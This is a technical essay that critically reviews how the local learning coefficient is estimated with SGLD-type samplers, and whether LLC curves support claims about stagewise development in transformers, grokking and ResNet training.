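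The curvatures do change, however. While parts of the matrix are still close to zero, some of the 25 directions are very shallow, and chains of 100 steps at a step size of 10⁻⁶ have time to settle only in directions with a curvature above about 18. The estimate probably rose because more directions became steep enough for the chains to settle in them. It is still a useful indicator of the network's approximate rank, but only because the sampler fails to settle in the shallow directions.

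### Other samplers

Preconditioning gives each parameter its own step size, whereas plain SGLD uses one for all of them. Furman and Lau showed the benefit by rescaling two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network in opposite directions without changing the network's function. When they set the step sizes by hand to compensate, the estimates stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. Without that adjustment, SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps.

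In practice the sampler has to find the step sizes itself. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step size by its square root, so parameters with large gradients take smaller steps. It scales the noise to match. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared this method with plain SGLD, with AdamSGLD, which also keeps a running average of the gradient itself, and with two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT.

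Their main benchmark used deep linear networks in four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps, with γ = 1, a million examples and the first 90% of the chain discarded. They measured both the error and how often a sampler put two networks in the correct order. Correct ordering matters more than absolute accuracy when researchers compare checkpoints. AdamSGLD, like RMSProp, worked across a wide range of step sizes, and these two samplers did best on both measures in the larger networks. Their advantage was clear at one million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million, and less clear at 100,000. Both ordered networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate values, so a curve can rank checkpoints correctly even when its absolute level is wrong.

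Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to AdamSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's estimates jump to orders of magnitude more than d/2, the theoretical maximum, and the loss spikes. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss.

However, RMSProp and the other adaptive sampler systematically overestimated the LLC at typical minima in small networks of two to five layers, where the benchmark could include such minima. The two momentum samplers were the most accurate overall in these networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. One possible cause is that their implementation omits a correction that Langevin samplers need when the step size varies with position. Without it, a sampler spends too much time where gradients are large and its steps are short. The loss tends to be higher there, which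 would raise the estimate. Nobody can yet check whether the bias persists in large networks, because calculating the true LLC of a typical minimum becomes infeasible as networks grow.

Every chain in the deep linear benchmark started at a minimum, so its results don't show what happens when a chain starts on a slope. The only test away from constructed minima was on attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on text for 75,000 steps. For one head, Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the LLC curves at four step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³. The RMSProp curves agreed better with one another than the SGLD curves did, and the loss spiked less often with RMSProp, but there was no true value to compare the curves with.

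## What this means for claims about how networks develop

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for reading an LLC curve as a record of development. This final version of their 2024 paper drops the verb "drives" from the title, and the abstract now offers only "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development.

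### Stages in two transformers

The language model has about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). It learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the Pile, a public collection. The regression transformer has about 50,000 parameters, and its task requires in-context learning (working out a rule from examples in the input).

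Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training and drew a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. The idea comes from the local free energy, nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n, because a Bayesian learner favours the region where this sum is lowest. With little data, the learner can favour a region with a small λ despite its higher loss. The loss term grows faster with n, so the learner eventually jumps to a region with lower loss and higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues treat ordinary training as analogous and interpret plateaus in the LLC curve as pauses between jumps, although they note many differences between the two processes.

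Each curve gave five stages. They then searched for changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure during each one.

| Training steps | Main change found | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | Change in chains' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | | | | |
| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases, uses position | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 |
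| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.25 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | −0.40 | +8.62 | 0.00 |
| 17,000–50,000 | None | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.26 |
| **Regression transformer** | | | | |
| 0–1,000 | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| 1,000–40,000 | Learns in context | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
| 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
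| 126,000–320,000 | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| 320,000–500,000 | None | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

The last column shows the change in the chains' average loss, which is calculated from the previous two columns by dividing the change in the estimate by nβ and adding the change in test loss. The value of nβ was 21.7 for the language model and 66.7 for the regression transformer.

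Some of the stages closely match changes in the model's behavior. Around the first boundary, the language model came closest to pure bigram prediction, which uses only the current token to predict the next. After previous-token heads and induction heads had formed a circuit that completes repeated sequences, the model got better at predicting the pieces of the name "Dursley" when the name had already appeared in a passage. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found similar stages.

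Other changes fell between boundaries. The regression transformer stopped improving its use of later examples at about 23,000 steps, in the middle of its second stage. In the language model, the heads that later became induction heads began connecting with first-layer heads thousands of steps before they did anything measurable. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large, "macroscopic" changes to show up as separate stages. They also drew the boundaries first and then looked for changes using many measures, and such a search will usually find something. The match would be stronger evidence if they had fixed the measures in advance.

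### What the estimates measure

Hoogland and colleagues call it "a priori quite surprising" that the estimator works far from a minimum. They cite Chen and colleagues as precedent, even though some of the estimates in that work were negative. Hoogland and colleagues relied on strong localisation to keep their own estimates stable, which affects what those estimates mean.

For the two-layer language model, γ was 100. (The 2024 version gave 100 in the text and 200 in a table, and the final version uses 100.) In the quadratic model, a direction with curvature h therefore contributes ½ · h/(h + 4.6) to the estimate, and the pull outweighs the loss wherever the curvature is below 4.6. The printed sampling rule contains an extra factor of ½ on the pull. If the code has it too, the threshold is 2.3. A one-layer model in the same paper used γ = 300, so its threshold is 13.8 without the extra factor.

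So the estimate is roughly a count of directions above some curvature, with a gradual cutoff. That cutoff can make the estimate too low, as an experiment with a known answer shows. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 500 data points and estimated the LLC after convergence. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and no degeneracy, so its LLC should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Two polynomials with different coefficients can't agree on a whole interval, so narrowing the interval can't create the degeneracy that Lakkapragada suggests as the explanation. The 500 data points fail to determine the coefficients only at degrees of 500 and above.

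Low curvature is the more likely explanation. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the squared error has a curvature of about 0.004 in the coefficient of x³ and about a ten-millionth in the coefficient of x¹⁰. With γ = 1 and the default nβ of about 80, the threshold is 0.012, so most of the coefficients have too little curvature for the sampler to detect.

Hessian statistics from Hoogland and colleagues partly answer the suspicion that their estimates only measure curvature. For the regression transformer, these statistics did not reveal three of the four stage boundaries. This is further evidence that the estimate isn't simply proportional to the total curvature. The estimate could still reflect the thresholded count, because a few very steep directions dominate the total, while each direction adds at most ½ to the count.

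Suppose a network's loss remains quadratic, with a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 10 in ten others. The total curvature is 1,100, and the LLC estimate is 3.9 with a threshold of 4.6. If the largest curvature falls to 500 and twenty more directions reach 10, the total drops to 800 but the estimate rises to 10.8. A better test would be to compute the whole spectrum of curvatures at each checkpoint, put it into the formula and check whether the result reproduces the LLC curve.

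The quadratic model may not apply, because the perturbations are large. With γ = 100, each parameter can move by about 0.1 in a flat direction of the language model. The LLC estimate rose by 57.7 between the start and end of training, so the perturbation raised the loss by 2.7 more at the end than at the start. Training itself reduced the loss by only 4.5.

The last column of the table shows this more clearly. The regression transformer's loss fell by 2.53 during its first two stages, yet chains started from the network after 40,000 steps had almost the same average loss as chains started from the untrained network. The perturbation apparently erased everything the network had learned. When that happens, the estimate has to rise by nβ times the fall in loss. With nβ = 66.7, the falls of 0.32 and 2.21 in the two stages give rises of 21.3 and 147, close to the reported 21.4 and 149. The induction-head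 stage of the language model fits equally well.

This calculation uses only the ends of each stage and assumes that the test loss is close to the loss on the sampler's data. If that holds, the LLC curve adds little to the loss curve in these three stages, beyond showing that the perturbation destroyed the gains. Hoogland and colleagues note that the regression transformer's first two stage boundaries are clearly visible in the loss.

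Singular learning theory also predicts that the LLC should rise as the loss falls. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* derives the corresponding prediction for reinforcement learning, that agents should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. A rising LLC estimate fits the theory, but it would also appear if the perturbation erased what the network had learned.

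The stages in which the LLC estimate falls are more informative. Between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, the regression transformer's estimate fell by 56 while its loss improved by only 0.12. The network had become much less sensitive to perturbation, which the loss curve does not show. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero, so that other parameters had no effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

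This is the best evidence in the paper that the estimates can track degeneracy. A threshold may even help here, because weights that are very small but not exactly zero create nearly flat directions, and an exact LLC would count those in full. The fall is hard to reconcile with the theory, though, because the jumps that motivated the stage boundaries raise the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues describe a full account of the falling stages as an open problem.

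The language model's estimate falls only once, by a much smaller amount (1.57). At these settings, a gradient of length 0.6 along flat directions would lower the estimate by the same amount, so a modest change in the gradient could cause this fall without any change in degeneracy. Two of the model's four boundaries depend on this fall.

### Where the boundaries fall

Hoogland and colleagues found plateaus by fitting a smooth curve to the estimates and calculating its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked a boundary where the slope was zero, or where its absolute value reached a local minimum below a set tolerance. They warn that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether time is on a logarithmic scale.

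These choices matter more for some boundaries than for others. Four of the eight boundaries are at a peak or trough, where the slope is zero on either time scale and no tolerance is needed. At the other four (steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model, 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression transformer), the curve slows down and then continues in the same direction, so whether they count as boundaries depends on the tolerance. The language model's last stage could be split further, but Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from this because the estimates are so noisy late in training.

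Lakkapragada ran into a similar difficulty when detecting transitions from the loss curve. Lakkapragada tested whether the duration of a transition depends on the change in free energy, using 60 runs of the toy model of superposition that Chen and colleagues had studied. The fitted line sloped upwards with a smoothed loss curve and downwards with a simpler method that skipped the smoothing. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive.

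### Discarded estimates

How researchers handle failed estimates can also change the shape of a curve. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues compared networks trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, using five seeds for each setting. Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true LLC of these networks, so the comparison relies on relative values under shared sampler settings. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and called them rare.

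Removing failures at random would only widen the error bars, which is the effect they report. But negative estimates are the lowest ones, so removing them raises the average. Suppose five runs give estimates of −60, −10, 15, 40 and 65 at an early checkpoint, and 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 at a later one. The average rises from 10 to 40. Without the two negative values, the early average is also 40 and the rise disappears. Removing divergent chains lowers the average if their estimates would have been high.

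Removing negative estimates does the most damage when they cluster. They are most likely early in training, when the network is still on a slope, so removing them would hide the part of the curve where the estimator is least reliable. They may also be more concentrated in some runs than in others. A network with a low learning rate takes longer to leave the slope, and removing its negative estimates would raise its early curve, the same direction as the effect Lau and colleagues found. This is less of a concern late in training, when most of their networks had reached near-zero training loss. The number of estimates removed at each checkpoint would settle the question, but Lau and colleagues don't report it.

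Comparisons can be unfair even when the networks share sampler settings. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η in any direction. That limit is 400 for the lowest learning rate in the ResNet18 experiments and 10 for the highest. The sampling chains were too short to equilibrate in directions with curvature below about 0.7. If high learning rates also push more directions below 0.7, the estimate will fall even when the LLC doesn't.

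Reporting in later work is still incomplete. Lakkapragada lists the step size, localisation strength and chain length for every experiment, and says that the settings were tuned for stability, but does not say how many estimates were negative or failed. The superposition runs used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 10 to 1,000 times larger than the values Chen and colleagues tuned by hand for critical points of that model, so failures would not be surprising.

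### Controls and comparisons

To show that an LLC curve tracks the formation of some structure, researchers also need to know how the curve behaves when the structure doesn't form. In another experiment, Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked (generalised after a delay). Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition in those 168 but left out the other 332, which could have served as a control by showing how much the estimate changes over a similar period without grokking.

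Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer model is another natural control, since the induction circuit needs two layers. But its chains used three times the localisation strength and step size of the two-layer model's chains, so the two models' curves aren't directly comparable.

Comparisons between fully trained networks are better supported. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) obtained estimates within a factor of two of the theoretical value for networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons. Among networks that generalised, the estimate grew linearly with the modulus, as theory predicts. For products of two matrices with a limited rank r, the theoretical LLC is 100r − 0.5r², and Lakkapragada's estimates fitted the curve 87.3r − 0.43r². These estimates were about 13% too low, but the curve had the right shape.

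*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) extends this kind of check by deriving exact LLCs for networks with quadratic units. It also reports that LLC curves track the emergence of generalisation. The exact values can confirm the estimates only where training ends at a minimum, not at intermediate points in training.

Researchers can compare parts of a network within a single checkpoint. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated separate LLCs for the components of a two-layer attention-only transformer. They tracked the heads as they took on distinct roles, and found a previously unknown circuit for multigrams (sequences of several tokens).

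This design avoids one problem with whole-network curves. When two heads share a checkpoint, a dataset and an nβ, the starting loss is the same for both and cancels out of the difference between their estimates. A general fall in the loss therefore can't make one head's curve separate from another's, though differences in slope and curvature still can. But other methods can check the multigram circuit without relying on the LLC.
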